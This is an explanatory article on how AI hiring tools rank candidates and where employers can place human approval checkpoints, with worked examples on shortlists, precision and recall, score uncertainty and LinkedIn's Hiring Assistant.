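# Human Approval Checkpoints, Ranked Shortlists and Correctable Results in AI Hiring Tools

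## How AI hiring tools work and where people keep control

Employers use AI hiring tools to describe jobs, find and assess candidates, and write to them. Many of these tools now run on large language models, which are trained on text and can draft an advert, compare a CV with a list of requirements or summarise an interview. Vendors and employers commonly promise that a person stays in charge of the decision. How much control that person has depends on where the software stops and waits for them, what it shows them and what they can change.

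### The five stages of hiring

A recruiter and a hiring manager do most of the work on the employer's side. The recruiter finds and screens candidates, and the hiring manager, who leads the team with the vacancy, usually makes the final choice. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide the process into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. They interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 and catalogued the AI functions of the products that came up.

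In job design, the hiring manager typically defines the role and a recruiter turns that into an advert. Writing job descriptions was the second most common AI function in the catalogue. Some teams use AI for more than the advert. One director of recruitment said that Gemini, Google's model, transcribes his team's conversations with hiring managers and picks out the themes, and that AI then helps write the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates. "We don't have to do too much beyond that," he said. He also said that his team makes no real hiring decisions with AI. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it helps decide what a good candidate looks like before anyone has applied.

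The next step is sourcing, in which the recruiter either advertises the job and waits for applications or approaches people directly. Searching candidate databases is the most common AI function in hiring, and it existed before ChatGPT. Newer tools also write the messages to the people they find.

At the screening stage, recruiters compare applications with the requirements, which is difficult when there are many applications. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws on evidence volunteered by over 30 employers. Its *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Employers used AI to score and rank CVs, written answers and psychometric tests. Some also used "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right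 to work in the UK. The ICO does not count the outcome of a kill question as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything about the person.

Interviews usually start with the recruiter and move on to the hiring manager and the team. AI writes questions, takes notes and summarises answers, and some products score the answers or conduct the interview themselves. One recruiter puts the AI summary straight into the candidate's file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts are there too, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them."

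Surati and colleagues found no AI function for the last stage, the offer, in the products they examined, though *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, a 2023 survey by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, described tools that suggest a salary range. People therefore keep the most visible control at the end, when they choose among a handful of finalists. But according to figures from the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 97% of applications never lead to a conversation (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026), so the outcome for nearly all applicants is decided at screening or earlier.

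### Scoring tools, chat assistants and agents

As Liu and colleagues describe it, a scoring tool collects data about each candidate, applies weights from a predictive model and produces a single number. Sorting candidates by that number gives a ranking. The tool stops there, and a recruiter has to decide what to do with the list.

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot responds to whatever a person types. One junior recruiter asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description and treats the answer as "a helpful tip". She could also ask for interview questions or a rejection email. Someone has to copy the output to wherever it goes next, so a person is involved in every step, though they may not read what they copy.

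The trade site Onrec, in *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), defines an agent as software that works through a series of tasks toward a goal, using only the access its owner has granted. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is a well-known example. Onrec draws a practical distinction between asking a tool to suggest something and allowing it to act. This affects control because an agent does not wait for a person after each step, as a chat assistant does after each answer. It continues by itself unless someone has built in a stopping point.

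Product labels are a poor guide to which kind of tool an employer has bought. Applicant tracking systems used to be little more than databases where employers kept vacancies, CVs and records of each candidate's progress, but the catalogue by Surati and colleagues lists two of them, Gem and iCIMS, as already offering agents.

### How many employers use them

Published estimates of AI use in hiring differ so widely that no single figure deserves much weight. In July 2026, O'Bannon (2026) published *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*. Two months later, Hale (2026) published *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*.

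SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, surveyed people in the field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In that sample, 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, while 54% had none in HR and no plans to add any during 2026. AI use in HR was more common in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These percentages are approximate because SHRM did not weight the sample and gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

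Adoption estimates probably vary partly because surveys define AI differently. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed 233 organisations, mostly midsize and large, a list of 31 products, and 62% used at least one. The most popular came from companies like LinkedIn and Workday, whose software a recruiter may use every day without thinking of it as AI. Results also depend on who runs the survey. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries for its autumn 2026 figures, and Human Resources Director reports that 52% of employers were already using structured AI interviews. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 27% for recruiting AI of any kind less than a year earlier, even allowing for fast growth and different countries.

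LinkedIn found in January 2026 that 93% of the recruiters it surveyed planned to use more AI that year, according to Onrec. However, 56% of the HR professionals in the SHRM survey said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

### Three features meant to keep people in charge

An approval checkpoint, sometimes called an approval node, is a point in the hiring process where the software stops until a named person approves, edits or rejects what it proposes. Greenhouse recommends one for AI interviews, with a recruiter reviewing the scores before any candidate advances or is rejected. Onrec calls it "a weak checkpoint" when a person clicks "approve" on an unexplained recommendation, and advises employers to give the reviewer enough time and information to challenge the recommendation.

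A ranked shortlist is the set of candidates an AI tool puts forward for a vacancy, ordered by its estimate of how well they fit. Every ranking has a cut-off below which people do not normally look. Someone may have chosen it deliberately, or it may just be where the recruiter stopped scrolling. The tool can show a stated reason next to each name, meaning the text or evidence that explains the candidate's place, such as the line in a CV that matches a requirement. A recruiter can check a stated reason against the application, which is not possible with a score alone.

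A correctable result is an AI output that the user can change, for example by editing the criteria, reordering the candidates or adding someone the tool left out. An override is a human decision that goes against the tool's recommendation. Correction lets users fix mistakes, and designers hope it will also reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than people do.

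### Control, trust, reliance and adoption

Arguments for these features tend to treat four separate things as one. A recruiter can have any one of them without the others, and the interviews by Surati and colleagues include an example of each.

Control is the power to change what happens to a candidate. A senior recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved. She also said, "I still feel I'm in control", explaining that she is responsible and the bot does only what she tells it. She does set the rules, but she has stopped exercising control over individual candidates.

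Trust is how far users say or believe they can depend on the tool, and it varies by task. One recruiter with 13 years' experience said of AI in screening, "I don't trust it at all in that aspect". But she also used AI to summarise interviews and reported having nothing left to do afterwards. If a survey asked her only one question about trust in AI, any answer would be misleading.

Reliance is how often users follow the tool's recommendations, right or wrong. The director of recruitment who builds rubrics with AI said his team had assessed candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed, and item seven did not belong in it. The team didn't need to believe in item seven to follow it, because they hadn't noticed it. This was also over-reliance, which means following a recommendation that the user had the information to reject, since the team had the rubric in front of them.

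Adoption means that people use the tool and keep using it, whether by choice or because they are told to. Being told to came up often in the interviews. One recruiter said, "The company is asking us to use it," and another's employer had made using more AI a corporate goal for the following year. High usage at such a company is weak evidence that its recruiters trust the tool or would keep using it if they had the choice.

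All 22 interviewees already used generative AI at work, and they described their habits from memory. Their accounts show that the four things do not always occur together, but not how often they occur separately.

### Deciding each case, or watching the process

Suppose that 400 people apply for one vacancy and 40 of them are suitable. An AI tool ranks all the applicants and shortlists the top 40. Of these, 28 are suitable and 12 are not, so another 12 suitable people fall below the cut-off. These numbers are invented and don't indicate how accurate any real product is. The example also assumes a true list of who is suitable, which no employer has.

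| | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the AI shortlist | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Below the cut-off | 12 | 348 | 360 |
| All applicants | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The hypothetical tool does much better than chance, since 40 names drawn at random would include about four suitable people. It still misses three in ten suitable candidates.

A person can review each application and decide its outcome before it takes effect, or let the software decide and monitor the overall process through totals, samples and complaints, stepping in when something looks wrong. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". UK regulation draws a similar distinction. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, says that meaningful involvement requires a person who can influence the outcome before it takes effect and has the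 authority and competence to change it. Employers may also automate the decision entirely, according to the ICO's discussion of *Meaningful human involvement*, but they must then add safeguards for candidates.

In the invented vacancy, a recruiter would have to read 400 applications to decide every case. At three minutes each, that takes 20 hours, and saving that time is a large part of why employers buy a ranking tool. The recruiter is more likely to read only the 40 applications on the shortlist, deciding each of those cases but acting as a monitor at best for the other 360. A recruiter who never looks below the cut-off is not even monitoring those. Even if the recruiter reads the shortlist perfectly and removes all 12 unsuitable people, leaving 28 good candidates, the 12 good candidates the tool missed remain below the cut-off.

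Employers seem to overlook the rejection stage, where the ICO found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable. The ICO concluded that some employers may wrongly class their tools as only supporting human decisions. The evidence came from volunteers rather than an audit, so it cannot show how common this is across the economy.

Monitoring can slowly recover some of the suitable applicants the shortlist misses. In the invented vacancy, one in 30 people below the cut-off is suitable, so a recruiter who spends an hour and a half reading 30 randomly chosen rejected applications will find, on average, one person who should have been shortlisted.

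## Choosing the points where a person must approve

Approval checkpoints are a compromise between having a person decide every case and having a person only monitor the process. The employer has to choose where the software stops for approval and make sure it does stop there.

### How a checkpoint works

Suppose an agent has found a promising candidate and drafted a message to her. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, offers a function for pausing at such a moment, the "interrupt". LangChain, the company that maintains LangGraph, documents how the pause and the restart work. The employer's developers design the rest, and a complete checkpoint would run like this:

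1. The agent reaches the point just before sending and stops. LangGraph saves the state of the run, meaning what the agent has collected and produced so far.
2. The recruiter sees the proposal: the recipient, the text, and the parts of her profile that led the tool to choose her.
3. The recruiter answers. Approving sends the message as it stands, editing sends the recruiter's version, and rejecting cancels it. Sending it back returns the agent to an earlier step with a comment, such as "too junior, search again".
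4. The system records who answered, when, and what they changed.
5. LangGraph loads the saved state, and the agent carries on with the recruiter's answer as new input.

For the record in step 4, a hiring system should take the approver's name from their login, because otherwise anyone with access could approve in a colleague's name. Dickinson, a developer, has published a guide to building such pauses for IT incidents. His design includes a list of pending approvals and fields for the approver's name and the reason for a rejection, but in his sample code the name is only text sent with the request.

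Developers can also put the pause for approval too late in a step. LangGraph restarts the whole step after a pause, so if the instruction to send a message comes before the pause, the candidate gets the message before anyone has approved it and again when the step restarts. LangChain therefore advises putting any action with outside effects after the approval.

LangChain also lets developers build the pause into a tool the agent uses, such as the function that sends email. That is probably the safest place for it in hiring, since the agent then has to stop every time it uses the tool, whatever steps led to it. Instructing the agent to "always ask before sending" is much weaker, because nothing stops the message if the agent fails to follow the instruction.

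### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. That is the right default for anything that reaches a candidate, because a busy manager's silence shouldn't count as approval. But candidates hear nothing during the wait, and the good ones may take other jobs.

A sensible rule is to remind the approver after a day or two, then pass the proposal to a named deputy, and finally let it lapse. A lapsed proposal goes back to the recruiter as unfinished work. The software must not carry it out or treat a lapsed shortlist as a decision to reject everyone on it.

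If an approver answers late, the facts behind the request may have changed. LangChain recommends that developers check outside facts again after a long pause, before acting. In hiring, that means checking that the vacancy is still open, that the candidate hasn't withdrawn and that the approver still has the authority to approve. If the proposal itself has changed, for example because new applicants have been added to the shortlist, it needs a new approval.

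### Why a checkpoint at the end comes too late

The final choice of whom to hire is the obvious point at which to require a person's approval, and most employers already leave that choice to people. Interviews by Surati and colleagues suggest that AI may have shaped much of the outcome by then.

The researchers messaged 560 people in the US who worked in hiring and reported using generative AI for it. Nineteen took part, and the researchers recruited three more through acquaintances and referrals. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed each participant for about an hour and asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire. The participants worked in eight industries and ranged from a recruiter with one year's experience to a director with 27.

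These recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But by their own accounts, AI had produced much of the information they based those decisions on. One director said AI finds patterns in his team's conversations and turns them into an ideal profile, then a job description, then an interview plan. He accepted that this also affects decisions, "because you are going to lean on it". Another director said the team's interview tool makes no decisions, then described asking it for everything a candidate had said about pay. A recruiter who screens applicants with her office's AI tool called it a filter and said she doesn't necessarily have to double-check it.

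The director whose team overlooked item seven in the AI-written rubric described using AI in all the supporting work "around the picking, and then just a little bit in the picking". That supporting work largely determines who is left to pick from. A hiring manager choosing among three finalists can turn down all three, but AI-written criteria determined who reached her, and she is comparing them through AI-written summaries. She can't notice an applicant whom a mistaken criterion removed in the first week. A checkpoint at the offer can't repair that mistake, so the first checkpoint has to come before the tool evaluates anyone.

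The interviews also help in deciding who should approve. Some junior recruiters worried about losing or never gaining the skills a reviewer needs. One said that when she reads out screening questions written by AI, "I'm just reading from a prompter". Another, asked which tasks AI shouldn't do, could not think of any. Recruiters like these may be good at other parts of their jobs, but they are poorly equipped to be the only check on criteria for a technical role.

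Surati and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, for instance by having recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see what the AI wrote. For job criteria, the hiring manager could list the essential requirements from memory before opening the AI's draft, though the researchers did not test this.

Their evidence has other gaps. Only 3.4% of the people they messaged took part, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. The paper is also inconsistent about how much participants used AI in screening. An appendix lists candidate filtering among the functions that nobody explicitly mentioned using, although the recruiter with the office filter had described something very similar.

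The researchers did not watch anyone hire or compare AI-written criteria with a manager's own, so they can't say whether AI made the criteria worse or whether an early checkpoint would have helped. But they did find repeated examples of AI shaping decisions that recruiters regarded as entirely their own. That seems enough to justify an early checkpoint, since reading one page of criteria takes little time.

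### Weighing the possible checkpoints

An employer could put a checkpoint at any of seven steps. To choose between them, the employer can consider how easily it can undo the step, what the step does to the candidate, how many cases there are, and what the person approving knows that the tool doesn't. The numbers in the table are based on the invented vacancy with 400 applicants and the assumption that eight of them reach an interview. The search and the first message happen only if the employer also approaches people who haven't applied.

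| What the person approves | How much there is to review | Can the employer undo it? | Who should approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job criteria and scoring rubric | One document | Yes, but after scoring starts everyone needs a new score | Hiring manager, after the recruiter |
| Search | One set of terms and filters | Yes, by searching again | Recruiter |
| First message | One text and a list of recipients | No | Recruiter |
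| Shortlist | 40 applications | Yes, until rejections go out | Recruiter, then hiring manager |
| Rejections | 360 applications | Rarely, once candidates know | Recruiter |
| Interview summary | Eight summaries | Yes, while a transcript or memory remains | Whoever held the interview |
| Offer | One offer | Only at a high cost | Hiring manager |

People who face constant requests for approval may start clicking through them, so requiring approval at all seven points isn't necessarily safer than requiring it at four or five.

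### Criteria, searches and first messages

The criteria should have the strictest checkpoint, because one document affects all 400 applicants. If the recruiter and the hiring manager each spend 20 minutes on it, the review takes 40 minutes of staff time. The manager knows things that job descriptions leave out, such as which skills the team can teach and why the last person left. The recruiter knows the market and can point out when a requirement would rule out nearly everyone at the salary offered.

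The person approving the criteria should check most carefully which qualifications the tool treats as required. Missing a "preferred" qualification usually moves a candidate down the list, while missing a "required" one may remove them altogether. The person also needs to approve the rubric, since a stray item can appear there but not in the criteria, or the reverse. Any later change, including one the tool suggests, should require approval again.

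Search is harder to check, because the recruiter sees only the people the tool found, and the tool can miss many others who are relevant. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), the makers of a sourcing agent, DINQ TalentScout, compare it with other systems on 691 hiring requirements. The 21 configurations tested found 93,444 relevant people between them. TalentScout found the most, 24% of that pool, and the next system found 13%.

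This is the makers' own test, and it is generous because an AI judge counted anyone as relevant unless they were clearly off-topic. Even so, the best system missed three-quarters of the people whom the systems together had found. A recruiter who carefully read every profile in its results would learn nothing about the people it missed. It is therefore more useful to approve the search terms, locations and filters than the list of names, and to occasionally run a second search with different wording. Recruiters are the right people for this because they know what people in the field call themselves. The harm from a bad search is hard to see, since people who never hear about a job can't complain, but the employer can easily fix it by searching again.

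A first message is different because the employer can't take it back. The harm to any one recipient is usually small, but a careless message might reveal a confidential vacancy or approach an important client's employee. The recruiter may be the only person who would notice. One participant in the study by Surati and colleagues spoke of "bitten-in-the-ass" moments, when recruiters had sent saved templates or AI-written messages without even glancing at them.

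Reading 100 personalised messages at half a minute each takes 50 minutes. A recruiter can save time by approving the basic text once, checking the recipients by name, and reading only the first few finished messages in full. Answers about pay or visas can sound like promises, so when replying to candidates, the software should use only answers that the recruiter has already approved, and stop when a candidate asks about anything else.

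### Shortlists and rejections

If a recruiter spends three minutes on each CV, reading the 40 shortlisted applications takes two hours, while reading all 400 takes 20. This saving matters because recruiters spend over half their time searching for candidates, screening CVs and building profiles, according to *xbench* (2025), a set of AI agent tests that professional headhunters helped design.

Recruiters also find suitable people fastest in the shortlist. In the invented vacancy, the recruiter finds one about every four minutes there, compared with one every 90 minutes below the cut-off, so it is understandable that recruiters stop at the cut-off.

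The recruiter should read the shortlist first and send perhaps eight names to the hiring manager, who would need another 24 minutes to review them. The manager knows the team, including whether it already has three people with the same strengths. Mistakes at this point are easy to correct as long as everyone who missed the shortlist is still waiting for an answer. The simplest protection is therefore to hold all rejections until the manager has approved the shortlist.

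The rejections still need their own checkpoint, because they affect the most people and few of those people will find out about a mistake. Reading all 360 would take 18 hours, which defeats the purpose of the tool, but the recruiter could read the 40 applications just below the cut-off in two hours and a random 30 from further down in another hour and a half. Together with the shortlist and the 40 minutes for the criteria, that comes to just over six hours, less than a third of the time needed to read everything. How many of the 12 missing people this would recover depends on whether the tool tends to rank such people just below the cut-off or much lower, which an employer won't know until someone reads some of the rejected applications.

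It's safer to base exemptions from human approval on the kind of action than on the applicant's score. Software can acknowledge that an application has arrived without asking anyone, but low scores need checking. If the tool misreads an unusual CV and gives it 5 out of 100, an exemption for low scores means nobody will review the mistake. Dickinson's incident system approves low-priority cases automatically and stops only for urgent ones, which may work well for IT incidents but would be risky in hiring.

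### Interviews and the offer

The interviewer should check the interview summary, ideally on the same day, because no one else on the employer's side heard the answers and memory fades. Each check is quick. At five minutes each, eight summaries take 40 minutes.

Omissions in a summary are harder to spot than errors. One recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues described telling a bot to summarise a candidate's experience with large corporate clients and then copying the result into the scorecard. Even if every sentence were accurate, the hiring manager would not learn what else the candidate had said. Before approving the summary, the interviewer should check whether anything important is missing and add it.

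A checkpoint is easiest to add at the offer stage, but in most companies a new one helps least there, because only one candidate is left to review and the hiring manager already makes that decision. It is still worthwhile to have the software wait for a person to approve the salary and contract terms if a tool drafted them, because the candidate may have resigned from another job by the time the employer notices a mistake.

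### LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant

LinkedIn's agent shows how a large vendor has placed its checkpoints. In 2023 the company was adding AI to single tasks, such as writing a message or a search. It then began asking whether AI could do "more of the workflow", one of its executives told HR Brew (2024). Joining the tasks removed the natural stops between them, which made checkpoints more important.

A few customers began testing Hiring Assistant in October 2024, and it became generally available in September 2025, according to ERE Weekly. ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*, which summarises posts by LinkedIn's engineers, is the fullest account of how it works. The article predates Hiring Assistant 2, which LinkedIn announced on 1 October 2026 with more memory of how each recruiter hires, so some details may have changed.

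The process starts with intake, when the recruiter supplies a job description and can add the hiring manager's notes. Hiring Assistant confirms the title, location and seniority, fills gaps from LinkedIn's job-market data, and proposes qualifications based partly on successful past hires. Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn’s Talent Solution* reports that Hiring Assistant separates required from preferred qualifications and lets the recruiter refine both. Early users needed more help with intake than LinkedIn had expected. In LeadDev's *How LinkedIn built an AI hiring agent* (2025), Prashanthi Padmanabhan, the LinkedIn vice-president who leads the engineering, says her team moved to a step-by-step questionnaire so that recruiters wouldn't have to write a perfect prompt.

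According to ByteByteGo, the recruiter must then review and approve the qualifications before Hiring Assistant evaluates any candidate. The interviews by Surati and colleagues point towards an early stop like this one. Its weakness is that the recruiter gives the approval, although the hiring manager knows the job better. Qualifications drawn from past hires will suit the job as it used to be, and the manager is the person most likely to know that it has changed. An employer can fix this without new software by requiring the manager's agreement before the recruiter approves the qualifications.

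Hiring Assistant then works in two modes. In the interactive mode, the recruiter refines the requirements in conversation and watches the results come in. In the other, the agent searches for and evaluates candidates in the background, and can get through thousands overnight. Padmanabhan told LeadDev that many users preferred to watch it work, even though they could have left it and come back later. Watching is probably worthwhile for a new vacancy, because the recruiter can spot a wrong requirement in the first 20 results and correct it before the agent applies it to thousands of people.

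When the results are ready, the recruiter sees evidence for each match and decides whom to contact. "We are not making the Hiring Assistant make autonomous choices," Padmanabhan said in Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*. LeadDev also describes an agent that recommends candidates and leaves real-world action to the user. But ByteByteGo says the outreach component writes and sends first messages and follow-ups, answers candidates' questions from material prepared at intake, and can schedule phone screenings.

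These descriptions are compatible if the recruiter chooses the recipients and the software handles the correspondence, but then the recruiter is approving people and not necessarily messages. A buyer should ask to see what happens between choosing a candidate and the message going out. Tech.co's *What Is LinkedIn Hiring Assistant?* reports that recruiters can opt out of individual processes and do them by hand, so those who want to write their own messages can.

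Some stops depend on the software's judgement. ByteByteGo describes a supervisor agent that coordinates the other agents and determines which decisions need a person and which it can safely automate. Padmanabhan also recommends that an agent pause and ask when it lacks information. Both are useful additions, but neither can replace a fixed checkpoint, because an agent that is confident but wrong won't pause. Computer Weekly reports that Hiring Assistant runs on LangGraph, which supports both fixed and agent-triggered stops, so the choice between them is a design decision.

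The same choice arises when the tool learns. Hiring Assistant observes whom recruiters message or add to their lists and suggests changes to the qualifications, which the recruiter must approve before they apply. The agent also refines its search queries by itself, based on which candidates turn out to match, and ByteByteGo describes no such approval for these changes. Skipping approval seems reasonable for changes in wording. It seems less reasonable if the refinements gradually narrow the search to a few companies or schools, because a recruiter would have to look at the queries to notice.

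ByteByteGo's account also describes no checkpoint for candidates whom Hiring Assistant rates poorly. LinkedIn says recruiters using the tool review 83% fewer profiles to find qualified matches. In the invented vacancy, the same reduction would leave 332 of the 400 applications unread, and the employer would have to add its own check before rejecting them.

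## Producing the ranked list of candidates

If a recruiter reads only 68 of 400 applications, the tool's ranking determines which 68. An employer needs to know how the tool produces that ranking and how much the order means.

### From criteria to a score

*Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which scores the candidates, sorts them by score and cuts the list. Sorting and cutting are trivial, so the ranked list depends almost entirely on the scoring.

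Some tools use a model that reads the job description and the CV together and returns a single match score. Developers typically train such a model on past decisions, such as which applicants recruiters invited to interview, so it also learns the recruiters' habits. The model is fast, but nobody can tell from the score which requirement a candidate missed.

Other tools have a language model score each CV against a rubric. The model receives the CV, the criteria and a description of what each score means, and returns a score for every criterion. A language model can also rank several CVs against each other without scoring them. *FAIRE* (2025), a study of racial and gender bias in CV evaluation, tested both methods.

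Where there are separate marks, the tool has to combine them, usually with a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the mark on the first criterion and w₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights for a project manager's job are 0.5 for planning, 0.3 for industry knowledge and 0.2 for writing. Ana gets marks of 90, 80 and 65, so her score is 45 + 24 + 13 = 82. Ben gets 70, 90 and 80, so his is 35 + 27 + 16 = 78.

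With equal weights, Ben would score 80 and Ana just over 78, so Ana leads only because someone judged that planning matters most. The person who approves the rubric should therefore approve the weights too. Some tools let recruiters adjust them later.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Someone with full marks for planning and industry knowledge but zero for writing would score 80 and rank above Ben. That may be fine if the team can teach writing. If a skill or licence is essential to the job, it belongs in a separate yes-or-no check before scoring.

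### Precision and recall at the cut-off

Precision is the share of people on the shortlist who are suitable. Recall is the share of all suitable applicants who made the shortlist. In the invented vacancy, 28 of the 40 people on the shortlist are suitable, so precision is 70%. The 400 applicants include 40 suitable people, 28 of whom made the shortlist, so recall is also 70%. The two figures match only because the shortlist has the same number of people as there are suitable applicants.

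Moving the cut-off usually improves one figure and worsens the other. The table is based on the assumptions that 17 of the top 20 candidates and 34 of the top 80 are suitable, and that each application takes three minutes to review.

| Length of shortlist | Suitable people on it | Precision | Recall | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 17 | 85% | 42.5% | 1 hour |
| 40 | 28 | 70% | 70% | 2 hours |
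| 80 | 34 | 42.5% | 85% | 4 hours |

An employer with one opening and 40 suitable applicants could reasonably stop at 20, though the 23 suitable people it never looks at may disagree. When a specialist job has only three suitable applicants, missing one is a real loss for the employer too, and the longer list is worth the extra hours.

Recruiters can measure precision as they work, because they read the shortlist anyway, but recall is much harder to measure. If a recruiter reads 30 random applications from the 360 below the cut-off and finds one suitable person, the best estimate is that 12 of the 360 are suitable. But a sample that small is compatible with anything from one to about 60, which puts recall between 30% and nearly 100%. An employer needs to pool samples from many similar vacancies to get a useful estimate. A vendor that quotes only precision doesn't show how many suitable applicants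 its tool missed.

### Why an exact order can mislead

Ana's lead over Ben, 82 to 78, may be too small to show that she is the better candidate. Suppose each score has a standard error of 4, meaning that it typically misses the candidate's true score by about four points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Ana's lead is 0.71 times that, so without other information, the probability that she is truly better is about 76%. For 95%, she would need a lead of more than nine points.

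An error of that size is plausible. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each scored the same applications four times. Depending on the model, the scores varied by up to half a point on average on a scale of 1 to 10, or roughly five points out of 100. Averaging four runs would halve that variation, but it would not correct consistent mistakes, such as a model always underrating people who have changed careers.

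*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell close candidates apart. The researchers had language models write CVs to match 186 job descriptions, then added or removed one, two or three relevant qualifications to create pairs in which one candidate was better by construction. The nine models tested could pick a candidate or call a tie. When the CVs differed by one qualification, the models picked the better one in 44% to 93% of cases, depending on the model tested and on which model had written the CVs. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%.

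Most of the failures were milder than those figures suggest. For the typical model, 93% of the errors were ties, in which the model missed a small difference between candidates, and only 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. A tool that always produces a full numbered list hides those ties. Larger and newer models did better, and the newest in the test date from 2025, so current ones probably separate close candidates more reliably. However, the test CVs were tidier than real ones, and on real CVs from a Reddit forum the success rate fell by nine percentage points on average.

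### Bands and Humble AI

A tool can avoid false precision by grouping candidates into bands and treating everyone in a band as equal. Under one long-standing rule in personnel selection, the first band includes everyone whose score is not reliably lower than the top score. With a standard error of 4, a difference is reliable at the usual 95% level only if it exceeds about 11 points. If the top score is 86, the first band runs down to 75 and includes both Ana and Ben.

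A candidate who scores 74 still misses a band that starts at 75, but the cut-off should at least fall between bands. If a recruiter plans to read 40 applications and the band ends at the 47th, reading the extra seven takes 21 minutes at three minutes each.

This rule assumes that every score is equally uncertain. Nair and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, the hiring-software company Workable and Lancaster University, estimated the uncertainty for each candidate separately. They were applying "Humble AI", an approach that asks designers to assume the model may be wrong, particularly about good people with unusual backgrounds. Their procedure has three steps:

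1. The software hides random parts of a candidate's profile and scores what is left. Repeating this gives a range of scores for that candidate.
2. It draws one score at random from each candidate's range, ranks everyone, and repeats the draw many times.
3. It counts how often each candidate lands in each place.

The software then has a probability for each place a candidate could take, such as a 20% chance of being third and a 5% chance of being thirtieth. The expected rank is the average of these places, weighted by their probabilities. The software also calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each place. Entropy is zero for a candidate who always lands in the same place and high for one who could land almost anywhere. The researchers suggest that people review high-entropy candidates by hand.

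They tested this on real job listings and anonymised profiles from a hiring platform, assuming 1,000 candidates per job and a recruiter who sees 50. Clusters of strong candidates stood out at the top, but the ranges for most of the others overlapped so much that their order meant little. Across 16 listings, the ordinary ranking and the new one had little in common. The overlap, meaning the candidates on both lists as a share of those on either, ranged from zero to 70%, with a median of 15%. At that median, two lists of 50 share about 13 names.

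The researchers conclude that rankings based on a single score can be arbitrary. They may be right, but hiding parts of a profile is a crude way to measure error, since a nurse should rank lower when the software hides her licence. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the method. Nobody knows which of these candidates would have done the job well, but the researchers also ran a simulation in which they knew the true order and added noise to the scores. Ranking by average place recovered that order much better than ranking by a single noisy score.

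Their prototype has a switch that sorts the main table by expected rank and adds a second table of high-entropy candidates. The recruiter can choose how many of those to see. Thirty recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers discussed the prototype for half a day and liked the idea. One participant noticed that a separate table could make the candidates look doubtful, when the uncertainty was in the model's predictions. The researchers now suggest mixing the two groups. They have not yet tested whether the design makes recruiters trust the tool more.

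### How a list directs attention

The order of a list affects how readers judge the items in it, even when that order is random. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, asked about 150 online reviewers to score job applicants' answers from 1 to 5. Each reviewer saw the answers in a different random order. The average score was 3.35, but answers that came first in a batch averaged 3.52. The 0.17-point difference equals the gap between the best candidate and the 12th, who was on the borderline for an interview. Answers also scored higher after a poor one and lower after an excellent one.

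The consultancy's remedy was to shuffle the answers separately for each reviewer. It had an interest in that result, because it had spun out a company whose hiring software does this. But the remedy takes almost no effort and suits bands, because if Ana and Ben are in the same band, neither should always appear first.

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) had 142 crowdworkers each choose candidates for ten jobs from ranked lists of 10 or 20 people. Only about a quarter of the choices came from the bottom half of the list. Much of that is sensible, since better candidates tended to be nearer the top. But even for jobs where the researchers had designed all the candidates to be about equally suitable, only 31% of the choices came from the bottom half.

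Showing full profiles led people to choose more often from the bottom half of the list, which got 27% of the choices when all the details were visible and 22% when people had to click for them. A longer list didn't by itself make people look further down, as lists of 20 drew slightly fewer choices from the bottom half than lists of 10. Asking for three candidates instead of one drew slightly more, though both of these differences could be chance. Telling people that AI had selected the candidates made no detectable difference.

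The researchers also watched 12 people with recruiting experience work through similar lists while thinking aloud. Most read from the top down, and some compared the rest to the first strong candidate. Participants guessed wrongly how the software had sorted the list, typically assuming it used years of experience or the number of matching skills. Showing the reason for each candidate's rank beside their name might have corrected these guesses.

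Expertise probably gives little protection against the influence of list order. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, reports that academics also favoured the first paper in a list of new papers, and that the effect on downloads was stronger in longer lists.

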